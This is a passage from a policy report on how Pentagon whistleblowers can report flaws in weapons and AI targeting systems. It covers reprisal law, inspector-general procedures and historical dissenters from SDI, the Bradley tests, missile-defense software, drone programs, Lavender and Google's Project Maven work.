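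Softer pressure is harder to prove. In June 2025, congressional staff invited Lieutenant Colonel Jacob Berry, who works in an Air Force medical group, to speak at a roundtable on toxic exposure at military bases. His lawyers at Empower Oversight (2025) wrote that his superiors first asked him to decline but later relented. Another officer might have declined out of concern for their career.

The law protects the analyst only if she gives classified material to someone entitled to receive it, over a system approved for it. It does not permit her to email a classified target list to a congressman's office. She can submit a hotline complaint on a classified network, and committee staff can arrange a secure meeting.

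Employees of the Defense Intelligence Agency and the other intelligence agencies have a separate route under a 1998 law. They can report an "urgent concern", meaning a serious or flagrant problem in an intelligence activity that involves classified information, to the Defense Department's inspector general. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible, and the secretary then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. If the inspector general rejects the complaint, the employee can still approach the committees after giving notice and following instructions on how to do so securely. Differences of opinion about public policy do not qualify. An analyst could use this route to report that colleagues are falsifying target checks, but not to argue that the agency relies too heavily on AI.

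Nondisclosure agreements can deter people from using these routes. In a letter to Hegseth, the House Oversight Democrats (2025) cited a Reuters report that the Pentagon had made officials sign agreements about its mission in Latin America, and worried that the signers would stop reporting wrongdoing to Congress. Federal law requires such agreements to preserve the right to report wrongdoing to Congress and inspectors general, but signers may not know this.

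### Three laws against reprisal

The analyst's protection depends on her employer.

| | Service member | Civilian employee | Contractor's employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main law | 10 U.S.C. 1034 | 5 U.S.C. 2302 | 10 U.S.C. 4701 |
| Who investigates | Department or service inspector general | Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency | Department inspector general |
| Time limit for complaining | One year after learning of the reprisal | None, but the Special Counsel can drop a claim more than three years old | Three years |
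| What decides the case | Whether the action would probably have happened anyway | Whether the disclosure contributed, and whether the agency can clearly prove it would have acted anyway | Same as for a civilian employee |
| Who can put it right | The service, including a board that corrects military records | Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employment cases | The department, which can order the company to reinstate her |
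| Access to a court | Only to challenge the board's decision | Appeal after the board has ruled | A new case before a federal judge and jury |

The laws also differ in which disclosures they protect. A sergeant is protected for any lawful communication with an inspector general or a member of Congress, whatever its subject. If she goes to her chain of command, she is protected only if the information concerns a kind of wrongdoing listed in the law. A contractor's employee is protected only for disclosing listed kinds of wrongdoing, even to an inspector general or Congress, and most of those kinds must relate to a Defense Department contract. Congress excluded the intelligence agencies from the ordinary civilian and contractor laws and gave their staff separate protections, which rely more on review within the executive branch.

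To prove reprisal, the sergeant must show that she made a protected communication, that someone took or threatened an unfavorable personnel action (or withheld a favorable one), that this person knew or suspected she had made the communication, and that the communication led to the action. Suppose an inspector general phones her commander about the log, and two weeks later he moves her off the targeting desk. If the new job suits her rank, the move may not count as an unfavorable action. If it does count, the timing helps her, but he can answer that she was too slow, because she spent nine minutes on each target while her colleagues spent three.

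He may be telling the truth. She was slow because she was checking the imagery, which is also how she found the nine buildings. An investigator would need to ask whether her speed had bothered him before the phone call and how he treated other slow analysts. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the sergeant loses. A civilian in the same position would have a better chance, because once she showed that her disclosure had contributed to the move, the agency would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have moved her anyway.

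Pressure to retaliate against a contractor's employee can come from the government customer. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Administrative Investigations* (2026) describes a case in which a government employee directed Goldbelt Integrated Logistics Services to remove a worker from a contract. The worker had made protected disclosures during a Navy investigation of that government employee. The law forbids a contractor to retaliate even at a department official's request, unless the official has authority to issue a binding directive and does so. A Palantir engineer's managers may still be reluctant to refuse such a request if the firm wants its contract renewed.

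An analyst can also lose her job by losing her security clearance. The law forbids agencies to revoke a clearance as reprisal, but since *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) the Merit Systems Protection Board has had no power to review the merits of a clearance decision. She would have to appeal within the executive branch while unable to do the work she was hired for.

### How often complainants win

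Between April and September 2025, the department's inspector general closed nine reprisal investigations and substantiated one. That case involved Honeywell, a contractor, so the inspector general substantiated no reprisal complaints from service members in those six months. The office also closed four investigations of officers accused of restricting communication and substantiated two. These numbers are too small to establish a reliable rate, and they exclude complaints that staff dismissed without investigating.

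The DoW Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2026) counts 15 completed investigations from October 2025 through March 2026, compared with 16 in the previous six months. Both totals combine reprisal, restriction and misconduct by senior officials.

A low substantiation rate can mean that most claims are unfounded, or that reprisal is hard to prove when a commander writes the records that explain his own decisions. The claims that inspectors did not substantiate include some serious accusations. A Navy captain said a rear admiral had punished him for disputing the official account of a candidate's death in SEAL training, and an Army colonel said a lieutenant general had investigated and reprimanded him for reporting abuse of authority.

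A substantiated complaint does not guarantee a remedy. The DoD Office of Inspector General gave updates on four cases it had substantiated, and none had led to a reported penalty or remedy by the end of September 2025. Officials were still reviewing two, including Honeywell's, and a third was waiting on litigation. In the fourth, an officer in a Georgia National Guard intelligence unit had restricted a soldier's communication, and an Army commander closed the matter without acting against the officer.

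Military reprisal investigations take a long time. The law requires investigators to notify the complainant and Congress when one runs past 180 days. GAO calculated in 2015 that the cases closed in the previous fiscal year had taken 526 days on average. That figure is old, but investigations can still be long. The department's inspector general opened a misconduct case against Major General Antonio Aguto, who had led US military support for Ukraine, in June 2024 and published the report in March 2026. A sergeant on a two-year posting could leave it before investigators decide whether her commander retaliated against her.

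### A dismissed inspector general and a seven-day test

On January 24, 2025, President Trump dismissed Robert Storch, the Pentagon's inspector general, along with more than a dozen inspectors general at other agencies. The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and specific reasons before removing an inspector general, but Trump gave neither. In September a federal judge found the removals unlawful but declined to reinstate Storch and the seven others who had sued, partly because the president could give proper notice and remove them again. Steven Stebbins ran the Pentagon office until Platte Moring took over. Moring had been a deputy general counsel in the defense secretary's office from 2019 to 2021, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General.

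The office still criticized the secretary after the dismissal. It was already investigating Hegseth's use of Signal, a commercial messaging app, to discuss strikes in Yemen, and in December 2025 it reported that he had broken department policy by sending sensitive operational information from a personal phone. Stebbins also reported no attempt by the department to interfere with the office's work from April through September 30, the day Hegseth signed a memo on how the military handles complaints.

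Hegseth issued the memo as part of a set that opens with the Department of War's *Reduction of Mandatory Training Requirements to Restore Mission Focus* (2025). He ordered the Army, Navy and Air Force to assess the credibility of each complaint within seven duty days, as far as the law permits, and then close it or open an investigation. Staff should treat a complaint as non-credible if it arrives more than a year after the event without compelling new evidence, or if it repeats an earlier one without new facts. Investigators must send written updates every 14 days to the complainant, the accused and the accused's commander. The services must also keep records on people who file repeated complaints without credible evidence.

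Hegseth told the services to explore using AI "with human oversight to classify and route complaints" so that they could meet the deadline. He did not order them to use software to judge whether complaints are credible. But if the sorting software was trained on old files in which almost nobody had complained about a model, it might send the analyst's report to an information-technology help desk, and an overworked reviewer with seven days might not notice the mistake.

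The memo's scope is also uncertain. Hegseth addressed it to the three service secretaries and told them to work with the department's inspector general, which suggests that it mainly governs the services' own offices. In December an expert told Defense One (2025) that it was still unclear what Hegseth had intended part of his guidance to cover.

Hegseth's main argument is about fairness to the accused. He told senior officers that "complainers, ideologues and poor performers" had "weaponized" the system. Some current and former officials told Reuters that people use complaints to settle scores, and that a complaint can delay a promotion or retirement. One official expected that fewer frivolous tips would give investigators more time for important ones. The inspector general's figures give this view some support, since the office closed three cases against senior officials in the six months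 to September 2025 and substantiated none. But an unsubstantiated complaint is not necessarily frivolous, and Hegseth's memo gives no figures for how many are.

Critics think the deadline will lead staff to discard good complaints. Dan Meyer, a former official in the inspector general's office, said in an article reposted by Tully Legal that investigators routinely start with a few sentences in an email and uncover major problems. They may now have to dismiss those emails for lack of time. MeriTalk quotes Andrew Bakaj, chief legal counsel of the nonprofit Whistleblower Aid, calling the policy "a direct assault on the whistleblower disclosure and protection system." The memo doesn't support a claim that strong, since it also tells the services to protect whistleblowers' rights. Bakaj is also concerned that people will stop reporting, which is easier to defend.

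The House Oversight Democrats argued that the memo conflicts with existing rules. Some of these conflicts look manageable. For example, a service has five working days to tell the department's inspector general about an allegation against a senior official, and it can do that while continuing a seven-day assessment. Their objection to the 14-day updates is more serious. The updates must describe the next steps in the investigation, so a supervisor who had falsified a target log could learn that investigators planned to copy it. Hegseth excluded "pre-decisional or deliberative information" from the updates, but even the date of an interview can warn the supervisor.

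The one-year limit works better for a single incident, such as a fistfight, than for a software fault that can last for years. An analyst noticed the changes at the Minab school in 2019, and the entry was still wrong in 2026. A service inspector general could treat the original mistake as the "event", which would make a complaint years too late, or could count each new use of the bad entry as an event. The rule on repeat complaints could also have stopped Korsak if he had returned to a service inspector general in 2021 with the same evidence. The analyst should therefore complain early and update her complaint as results come in, because new results might count as new facts.

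### Anonymous complaints

Anonymity is the obvious protection for someone who doubts that the reprisal laws will protect them. Nextgov's *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about continued inspector general independence* (2025) reports that Hegseth promised "No more anonymous complaints" in his speech on the day he signed the memos. The inspector general memo does not order inspectors general to identify everyone who complains, although the Daily Herald reported that he had signed such an order. A companion memo on harassment and discrimination replaced anonymous reports with confidential ones, in which a trained official knows who is complaining. The Army applied that change in August 2026, according to Nieberg's *Army ends anonymous reporting for harassment complaints* (2026).

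Anonymous complaints to inspectors general became harder to pursue. *Hegseth wants AI used in inspector general investigations* (Nieberg, 2025) quotes Hegseth's definition of credible evidence, which begins with "attributable or corroborated information." Nobody can attribute an unsigned complaint, so it needs corroboration. As Defense One pointed out, the order to track repeat complainants creates a further difficulty because staff cannot link complaints from people who don't give their names.

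On October 6, 2026, Hegseth went further and restricted anonymous complaints. According to J News Network's *Hegseth orders Pentagon overhaul of inspector-general complaint rules* (2026), a local outlet's account of his video statement, inspectors will consider them only if they allege fraud, waste or abuse, or give detailed and believable evidence that someone has broken the law, committed some other serious wrong or put the public in real danger. He said the change would spare commanders from investigations based on speculation, personal grievances or hearsay while still protecting people who report real misconduct.

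Many serious tips would pass that test. Retired Admiral Robert Burke was sentenced to six years in prison for bribery in September 2025. A former senior official told Reuters that the case began with a call to a hotline, and bribery would qualify under either heading. The investigation of Aguto followed three anonymous complaints in five days, and whether those would qualify today depends on how much detail they contained.

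An anonymous complaint that a targeting model ranks buildings oddly would probably fail. The analyst's could pass, since she has nine examples and a false log, but her examples are classified. She would have to submit them over a classified network, which records who logs in. Leaving her name off the complaint would hide it from her supervisor for a while, but might not hide it from anyone who can check those records. A confidential complaint may be better for her, because investigators can ask her questions and she can later prove that she made a protected communication.

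### What inspectors have examined about AI

The Pentagon's inspector general has reviewed AI programs several times, focusing mostly on how the department manages, protects or buys them. In 2020 auditors found that the department lacked an adequate framework for governing its AI and that some offices and contractors had not properly secured AI data. A 2022 evaluation covered how officials managed Maven's contracts. In 2025 evaluators examined Replicator, a program to field large numbers of autonomous drones and other systems, and assessed how well officials had selected equipment to meet the needs of US forces in the Pacific. They made one recommendation and did not release the report.

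The report most relevant to the analyst came out on February 11, 2026, 17 days before the war with Iran began. It evaluates how the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite and aerial imagery, has integrated Maven. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) lists only the report's title and number, and says it is classified and has no redacted version. Inspectors may have found the same problem with old imagery that she did, or they may have looked only at budgets and staffing.

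Moring is also now the lead inspector general for Operation Southern Spear, the campaign that includes the boat strikes, and for a classified operation that the office does not name. He must report regularly on both, which gives him a reason, even without a complaint, to ask how forces choose their targets. The analyst can cite the Maven report by number in her complaint and ask investigators, who can read it even if she can't, to check her nine buildings against it.

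## Engineers and officers who disputed earlier weapons programs

An engineer who thinks a whole weapon will not work as promised has to convince people who have already spent money on it that the design is flawed. David Parnas, Colonel James Burton and Nira Schwartz tried to do this in the 1980s and 1990s. Parnas argued that nobody could ever trust the software for a national missile shield. Burton wanted the Army to fire real anti-tank weapons at a fully loaded armored vehicle. Schwartz accused a contractor of overstating how well its software could tell a warhead from a decoy.

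### Parnas and the missile shield

In March 1983 President Reagan asked scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The resulting research program, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), explored using weapons in space and on the ground to shoot down Soviet missiles throughout their flight. Software would have to detect the attack, track the missiles, pick out the warheads, assign weapons and check the results, most of it within half an hour.

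Parnas, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, had worked on military software for years, including the software that aimed weapons on a Navy attack aircraft. In 1985 he joined a panel that advised the "Star Wars" program on computing and paid its members $1,000 a day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel*. He resigned on June 28 and sent eight short essays with his letter.

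Parnas (1985) started from a difference between software and older kinds of engineering in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*. A beam bends slightly more under slightly more weight, so a few measurements are a good guide to how it behaves under the loads in between. In software, a tiny change in the input can produce a completely different result, and there are far too many cases to check. A program that depends on 100 yes-or-no conditions can face more than 10<sup>30</sup> combinations. A computer testing a billion combinations a second would need about 40 trillion years to test them all.

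Programmers usually put software to use and then fix what goes wrong. Parnas recalled that trucks carrying computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls, and that programmers flew out to Navy ships by helicopter. The missile shield would allow no such period of repair, because nobody could stage a full Soviet attack as a rehearsal, and a real one would be over before anyone could correct an error. The Soviets could also change their decoys on the day of the attack, and would be destroying parts of the system while it ran. Parnas knew of software that kept working when components failed, but only when the failures were rare, predictable and unrelated, the system had spare capacity, and missing a deadline did no lasting harm. He thought the shield would meet none of these conditions.

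David Parnas didn't expect better tools to make the Strategic Defense Initiative's software trustworthy. The artificial intelligence of the time often consisted of rules that programmers added whenever the old ones failed, which made the programs' behavior hard to predict. Mathematicians could prove small programs correct, but the ones he had seen proved were well under 500 lines long. Proof tools are far more powerful today, but his other objection still stands. A proof shows only that a program matches its specification, and nobody knew enough about a future attack to write a specification they could trust.

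### The Eastport group's reply

The panel Parnas had left, the Eastport Study Group, reported in December 1985. Its *Summer Study 1985* (1985) concluded that technology available within several years could produce the software. The panel also agreed with much of what Parnas had said. It criticized contractors for designing the weapons first and treating the software as an accessory that would take less than five percent of the cost. It found that none of the designs it had seen dealt adequately with testing, and it conceded that nobody could test the whole system short of a war.

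The group proposed a looser design in which separate battle groups could fight largely on their own. Engineers could then test a few battle groups and infer how the rest would perform, whereas they would have to test everything together if one central program coordinated every weapon. The group estimated that tight coordination would improve performance by only about 20 percent in some cases, so giving it up would sacrifice fairly little performance. It pointed out that planners already reason this way about nuclear missiles. If a missile hits its target in 16 of 20 tests, they expect roughly 80 percent of such missiles to do so in war, although nobody has ever launched them all at once.

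This reasoning works only if the parts fail independently. Suppose each of 100 battle groups has an 80 percent chance of working. If they fail for unrelated reasons, about 80 will work, and it is extremely unlikely that fewer than 60 will. But if they all run the same program, and the 20 percent is the chance that a new Soviet decoy defeats it, then either all 100 will work or none will, and testing a few against old decoys would not show which.

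The Eastport members recommended using several different designs so that one error would not appear everywhere. They also wanted research on whether separate teams of programmers tend to make the same mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment on this in 1986, using 27 programs written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than chance would explain. Using different designs could still help, but engineers could not assume that the designs would fail independently.

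Lin (1985), in *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense*, thought that reliable software for such a defense might be impossible. Cohen and Seitz, in *Star Wars Software*, replied for the Eastport group that Lin and Parnas were addressing their own concerns instead of the group's report. John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, argued that simulated battles could be more demanding than a real attack, and wrote that the critics had "no basis in computer science for predicting its failure" (McCarthy, 1985). Simulations can overload a program with more missiles than any enemy owns, but they are less useful for testing how it handles surprises, because their writers can include only the tricks they have thought of.

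Much of the disagreement was about how well the shield had to work. Parnas took literally Reagan's goal of freeing the country from the fear of nuclear missiles, which would require extremely high confidence in the software. The program's officials wanted only to make Soviet planners doubt that an attack would succeed, and a defense with a one-in-five chance of total failure might do that. Parnas could answer that the public was paying for what Reagan had promised, and he did question whether it was honest to continue the program on the strength of the hope Reagan had raised.

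Congress asked its technical advisers, the Office of Technology Assessment, to study the question. Both Parnas and Charles Seitz of the Eastport group served on the study's advisory panel. The office's report, *SDI* (1988), concluded that there was a significant probability of a "catastrophic failure", defined as a loss of at least 90 percent of the system's performance, the first time it was used in a war. SDI officials replied that they could test the software adequately, and that the military had fielded other systems, such as the Minuteman missile, without a complete test. The Defense Department kept the last three chapters, on how an enemy might defeat or attack the shield, out of the public version.

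Parnas suffered little for his dissent. In *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (1987), he told an interviewer that he had expected to lose all his military contracts at once and was surprised that he had not. His arguments also reached senior officials. His letter and essays appear in a list of National Security Council papers from September 1985, the Reagan Library's *Matlock Chron (Approved/Disapproved) September 1985 (3/6)*. The government never built the shield Reagan described, and in 1993 the Clinton administration replaced the program with a more limited one. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed and the space weapons had cost and technical problems of their own, so it is hard to credit Parnas with much of this outcome.

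### Burton and the Bradley

The Bradley Fighting Vehicle carries soldiers into battle alongside fuel, missiles and cannon ammunition. In the early 1980s Burton, an Air Force colonel who worked on weapons testing in the defense secretary's office, feared that a hit would set these off and kill the soldiers inside. He wanted the Army to load a Bradley as it would for combat, fire Soviet-type weapons at it and record what happened to the crew.

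The Army preferred to estimate the damage with computer models. When Burton's office proposed live-fire tests across the services in 1983, the Joint Chiefs of Staff questioned whether they were necessary, on the grounds that simulation had generally succeeded. GAO's *Live Fire Testing* (1987) explains that the models rested on little evidence. Much of the data for armored vehicles came from Canadian trials that ended in 1959. The most common measure of damage depended mainly on engineers' judgment, and people who used the results often did not know this.

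That measure was the probability that a hit will destroy the vehicle. It is one of three numbers that determine a vehicle's chance of being destroyed:

P(destroyed) = P(engaged) × P(hit, if engaged) × P(destroyed, if hit)

In GAO's example, the three probabilities are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.5, so the vehicle has a 14 percent chance of being destroyed. A live-fire test measures only the last, the chance that a hit destroys the vehicle, because the testers make sure of the hit. The Army could therefore correctly say that a Bradley that burned on the test range might still survive a war by staying out of sight. But designers can reduce the last probability by moving the ammunition. If they cut it from 0.5 to 0.25, the overall risk falls to 7 percent with no change in tactics.

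In 1985 the Army fired ten shots at fully loaded Bradleys and aimed all of them away from the ammunition. Its testers considered the effect of hitting ammunition well known, and wanted to learn something new from each shot without losing too many vehicles. This approach made sense for improving a computer model, but it was misleading as a way to estimate casualties. If 30 of every 100 hits in combat struck ammunition and destroyed the vehicle, and 10 percent of the other hits also destroyed it, the true loss rate would be 37 percent per hit. Tests that avoided the ammunition would put it at 10 percent.

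Burton monitored the tests for the secretary's office and reported casualties per shot, while the Army concentrated on damage to the vehicle. GAO's *Bradley Vehicle* (February 1986) supported him on the main point. GAO found that the Army had set test conditions that made the Bradley look less vulnerable and had left expected casualties out of its report. The Army had also tested only the five-person cavalry version, not the nine-person infantry version. In 1987, GAO noted that earlier investigators had not concluded that the Army chose its shots to deceive, but that any choice based on judgment was open to unconscious bias.

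The Army had also fired at other vehicles for comparison, and told Congress that the Bradley was less vulnerable than one of them. It had loaded that vehicle with substitute American ammunition, which was generally more explosive than the original and could have made the vehicle burn more violently. The testers discussed this problem candidly in a draft, and thought it could have affected only one of the ten comparison shots. The Army's report to Congress did not mention the substitution, so members could not judge whether the testers were right.

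On January 28, 1986, Burton testified before a House Armed Services subcommittee, as did the Army's vice chief of staff. Later that year Congress required realistic tests in the defense authorization act for fiscal 1987. Section 910 barred a major new system from going beyond low-rate production until testers had fired likely enemy weapons at it while it carried its fuel and explosives. The section also made crew casualties a primary concern and required testing early enough for designers to fix any flaws it revealed. The secretary of defense could waive the requirement by certifying to Congress that the tests would be unreasonably expensive and impractical. Section 121 ordered more tests of the Bradley itself, comparing the Army's improved version with one configured to minimize casualties.

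A second round of tests began in March 1986, but the Army suspended it because of a disagreement with the Defense Department, according to a second GAO report published that November, also titled *Bradley Vehicle* (1986). The department and the Army asked a board of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, how to choose shots fairly. The board selected points of impact at random from the pattern of hits expected in combat. Random selection settled the argument over aim, but there were too few shots for precise results. The Army planned to compare two versions of the Bradley with 12 matched pairs of shots. To meet the usual statistical standard, one version would have to do better in at least ten pairs, because two equally good vehicles would split the pairs nine to three or more unevenly about 15 percent of the time.

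The Air Force ordered Burton to a post in Ohio in 1986, and he retired instead. His memoir, *The Pentagon Wars* (1993), is a partisan account, but GAO had independently criticized the tests. GAO's *Army's Modifications To Improve the Bradley Fighting Vehicle's Survivability, Reliability, and Performance* (1987) reports that the Army decided to rearrange the ammunition inside the Bradley because of test results. By 1990 the Army's modifications also included thicker armor, turret liners to protect the crew from flying debris, and new fuel storage, according to GAO's *Bradley Vehicle* (1990). The live-fire requirement is still law, and the test office that Hegseth cut in 2025 oversees it.

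### Schwartz and the decoys

After SDI ended, the Pentagon worked on a smaller defense against a few missiles. Its interceptor would release a kill vehicle, a device that finds a warhead in space and destroys it by collision. An attacker can release decoys alongside the warhead, and because space has no air to slow the lighter objects, a balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. As the Eastport Study Group had explained, the two separate only when they reach the atmosphere, and by then it is too late for the kill vehicle to intercept the warhead.

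The kill vehicle's infrared sensor detects each distant object as a point of light that brightens and dims as the object spins or tumbles. Software compares features of this signal with reference data on how the engineers expect a warhead and each decoy to look. Suppose the software chooses correctly 95 percent of the time when one warhead and nine decoys look as expected. If the attacker makes the decoys spin like the warhead, or hides the warhead inside a balloon, the software might do no better than a random guess, which is right 10 percent of the time. The software would still score 95 percent in a test that used only the expected decoys.

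Nira Schwartz joined the defense contractor TRW as an engineer in 1995 and worked on software for a kill vehicle that Boeing hoped to sell to the government. The software was meant to distinguish warheads from decoys. Schwartz concluded that it could not do so reliably and that TRW was telling the government otherwise. TRW dismissed her in early 1996. That April she sued under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue a contractor for defrauding the government and keep part of any money recovered. TRW denied her allegations.

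In a June 1997 test that did not attempt an intercept, the kill vehicle's sensor flew past a mock warhead and a set of decoys. TRW reported that its software had afterward identified the warhead from the recorded data. Defense Department investigators examining Schwartz's claims consulted outside experts. Nichols Research, a contractor that already worked for the missile-defense program, found that the software met the contract's requirements but depended heavily on advance information about what the targets would look like. In 1998 a second team, which included scientists from federally funded laboratories, found weaknesses but judged that the software was well designed and worked properly. The team predicted success in a later intercept if the targets behaved as expected.

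Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied the same flight and reached the opposite conclusion. In May 2000 he wrote to the White House that the sensor could not reliably tell the objects apart and that officials had concealed this. The Pentagon responded by classifying his letter. Both sides could have been partly right, because the reviewers mainly asked whether the software met TRW's contract requirements against known objects, while Postol asked whether the defense would work against an enemy who chose the decoys.

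Members of Congress asked GAO to investigate the dispute, and it published two reports in February 2002, both titled *Missile Defense*. GAO found that Boeing and TRW had disclosed the flight's main results and limitations to program officials, including that the sensor had not cooled to the intended temperature and that electrical noise had made it detect objects that were not there. This weakened the charge that the companies had hidden the flight's problems from their customer. But GAO found that the laboratory team had never processed the raw flight data or developed its own reference data. The team had used TRW's, so its work could neither prove nor disprove TRW's claim that the software had found the warhead.

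By then the program no longer planned to use the software Schwartz had criticized, because it had chosen a competing kill vehicle from Raytheon in December 1998. Her lawsuit continued without the Justice Department, which had declined to join it in 1999. The government later told the court that a trial would expose state secrets, and in early 2003 the judge dismissed the case before a jury could decide whether she was right.

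### What gave an objection force

| | Parnas | Burton | Schwartz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent technical evidence | Congress's advisers shared his main worry | GAO confirmed that the tests were unrealistic | Reviewers disagreed, and the laboratory team relied on TRW's data |
| Help from Congress | A study | Hearings, then a law | A GAO inquiry |
| Test outsiders could repeat | None short of war | Firing at a loaded vehicle | None without classified data |
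| Cost to the objector | A seat on a panel | A military career | A job and seven years in court |
| Change to the weapon | None clearly due to him | Safer storage, more armor | None clearly due to her |

Burton's main advantage was that he could ask for a simple test. A member of Congress did not need to understand a vulnerability model to see why the Army should fire at a Bradley with its ammunition on board. Lawmakers could write the test into a statute, and other people could repeat it after Burton had left. Schwartz's claim was just as specific, but Congress had no simple demonstration to order when experts disagreed about it. Outsiders needed the raw sensor signals and the reference data to check the claim, and the government controlled access to both.

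Parnas argued that the decisive experiment was impossible, so he had none to propose. He could rely on his reputation and on reasoning that other computer scientists could check without a security clearance, which was enough to get a serious hearing. But nobody could settle the matter, and officials who wanted to continue could always cite the Eastport group.

Congressional support helped most when lawmakers had something specific to require. They took an interest in all three disputes, but only Burton's gave them a test they could make a condition of production. Their support did not save his career, which is a reason to put a demand for testing in writing early, in a form that someone else can take over.

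Three cases cannot show how often technical dissent succeeds, and these three are famous because the objectors went public. Many people with the same doubts keep quiet. Parnas said that scientists who knew Reagan's missile shield was unrealistic had told him the program was "good for my laboratory", and old friends wrote to him that any way of getting research money was legitimate. If most engineers with doubts stay silent for such reasons, the public record covers only the few who spoke out, who may have had stronger evidence, less to lose or a quicker temper.

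The record also misses people who won their disputes without publicity. In 1971 the Navy asked Parnas to review a new computer design, which he found inept. He joined scientists at the Naval Research Laboratory in opposing it, and after several years they persuaded senior officers that the design was a waste of money. Nobody had to resign, and the dispute is probably known today only because Parnas became well known for another one.

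## Objectors in drone warfare and AI targeting

Parnas, Burton and Schwartz criticized weapons that had not yet been used in battle. Most of the people who objected to drones and targeting software were operators and analysts who had already helped kill people with them. They knew how the work was done on an ordinary night shift, which test reports seldom cover, but they could prove little of what they knew without revealing secrets.

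### Drone crews and Daniel Hale

In November 2015, four Air Force veterans wrote an open letter to President Obama, his defense secretary and the head of the CIA. Brandon Bryant, Michael Haas and Stephen Lewis had been sensor operators, who aim a drone's camera and guide its missiles with a laser. Cian Westmoreland was a technician who had helped set up a station in Afghanistan that relayed the drones' signals. The four men wrote that strikes were killing innocent people and that the resulting anger helped the Islamic State recruit.

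Bryant has said that when he left the service in 2011, his unit gave him a sheet listing 1,626 people killed in missions he had worked on. Haas described colleagues who called the children on their screens "fun-size terrorists." Westmoreland never saw a target and learned what his work had done from his personnel file, where an evaluation credited him with supporting more than 200 kills. This makes his position the closest of the three to that of an engineer who maintains a targeting model today.

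The veterans released no documents, and the government did not prosecute them. In July 2016 the Obama administration published its first count of civilians killed by US strikes outside war zones, reporting between 64 and 116 deaths in 473 strikes over seven years. Human rights groups had demanded such a count for years, so the letter was at most one influence among many. In 2019 President Trump ended the requirement to publish annual figures.

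As an Air Force signals analyst in Afghanistan in 2012, Daniel Hale helped find targets by tracking their phones. In 2014, as a contractor at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, he printed classified reports on the drone program and gave them to a reporter. The Intercept published them in October 2015 as *The Drone Papers*. One report covered Operation Haymaker, a campaign in northeastern Afghanistan. Between January 2012 and February 2013, US airstrikes in the campaign killed more than 200 people, only 35 of whom were the intended targets.

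An unintended death is not necessarily a civilian death, because a man riding with a Taliban commander may be a fighter too. But the figures allowed outsiders to ask how many of the other 165 or more people killed the military could identify, which they could not have asked from a veteran's memories alone.

Hale pleaded guilty in March 2021 to one count under the Espionage Act. Defendants charged under that law cannot argue that the public needed the information they disclosed. That July, Judge Liam O'Grady sentenced him to 45 months in prison and told him he could have spoken out about the killing of innocent people without taking documents. A month after *The Drone Papers* appeared, the four veterans had spoken out in the way the judge described, but their letter contained no figures that the Pentagon had to explain.

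### Unit 8200 and the Lavender list

Unit 8200 intercepts communications for the Israeli military. In September 2014, 43 of its reservists and veterans wrote to Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and the military's commanders, refusing to take part in any more operations against Palestinians. They said the unit collected details of innocent people's sex lives, illnesses and debts to pressure them into becoming informers.

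The signers were selective objectors. Israel's Supreme Court had ruled in 2002, in *Zonschein v. Judge Advocate General*, that the army did not have to excuse reservists whose only objection was to serving in the occupied territories. The military complained that the signers had gone to the press before taking specific allegations to their officers. About 200 other members of the unit signed a letter against them. In January 2015, the military dismissed the refusers from reserve duty.

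An earlier refusal in the unit had stopped a strike, according to Ronen Bergman's *Rise and Kill First* (2018). After a suicide bombing in Tel Aviv in January 2003, a young intelligence officer was ordered to tell the air force when people were inside a Palestinian building, whoever they were. He decided that the order was manifestly unlawful and withheld the information, and the air force did not bomb the building. His commanders removed him from his post. His refusal worked because the pilots needed information that only his desk could supply. Software that automatically combines phone signals and drone video could have sent the same information without him.

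In April 2024 six Israeli intelligence officers anonymously described an automated system called Lavender to Yuval Abraham, a journalist at +972 Magazine and Local Call. The military used Lavender in Gaza after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. The officers said it scored residents on how closely they resembled known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, using signs such as sharing a chat group with a known militant or changing phones often. At one point it had marked as many as 37,000 people.

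According to these officers, staff checked a random sample of several hundred names early in the war and found that about 90 percent were correct. Commanders then allowed analysts to treat the list as reliable. An officer typically spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorizing a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, since the armed groups had no women. At that speed, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks.

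If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the names were wrong, and checking a target's sex would catch only the women among them. The 90 percent figure also depends on who counts as a militant. One source said the developers had trained the system partly on employees of the Hamas-run internal security ministry, whom he did not consider militants. A reviewer who shared the developers' definition would have counted a ministry employee as a correct match.

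The Israeli military denied the central claim, saying it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and said analysts must examine each target independently. Much of this response concerns what the rules require, whereas the officers described what people did under pressure. Six anonymous accounts can't show how common this conduct was, and the logs that could are secret.

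Not all of the officers saw their accounts as a protest. One told Abraham that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another said he had "zero added value as a human" beyond giving his approval. The officers described doing the work, and the published accounts include no case of an officer refusing to approve a name.

### Google leaves Project Maven

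In 2017 the Pentagon hired Google to help Project Maven detect objects in drone video. Employees found out, and in April 2018 more than 3,000 of them signed a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to cancel the work and promise that Google would never build warfare technology. The letter later passed 4,000 signatures, and about a dozen people resigned. Google answered that its software only flagged images for people to review. In June it said it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. It dropped that pledge in February 2025.

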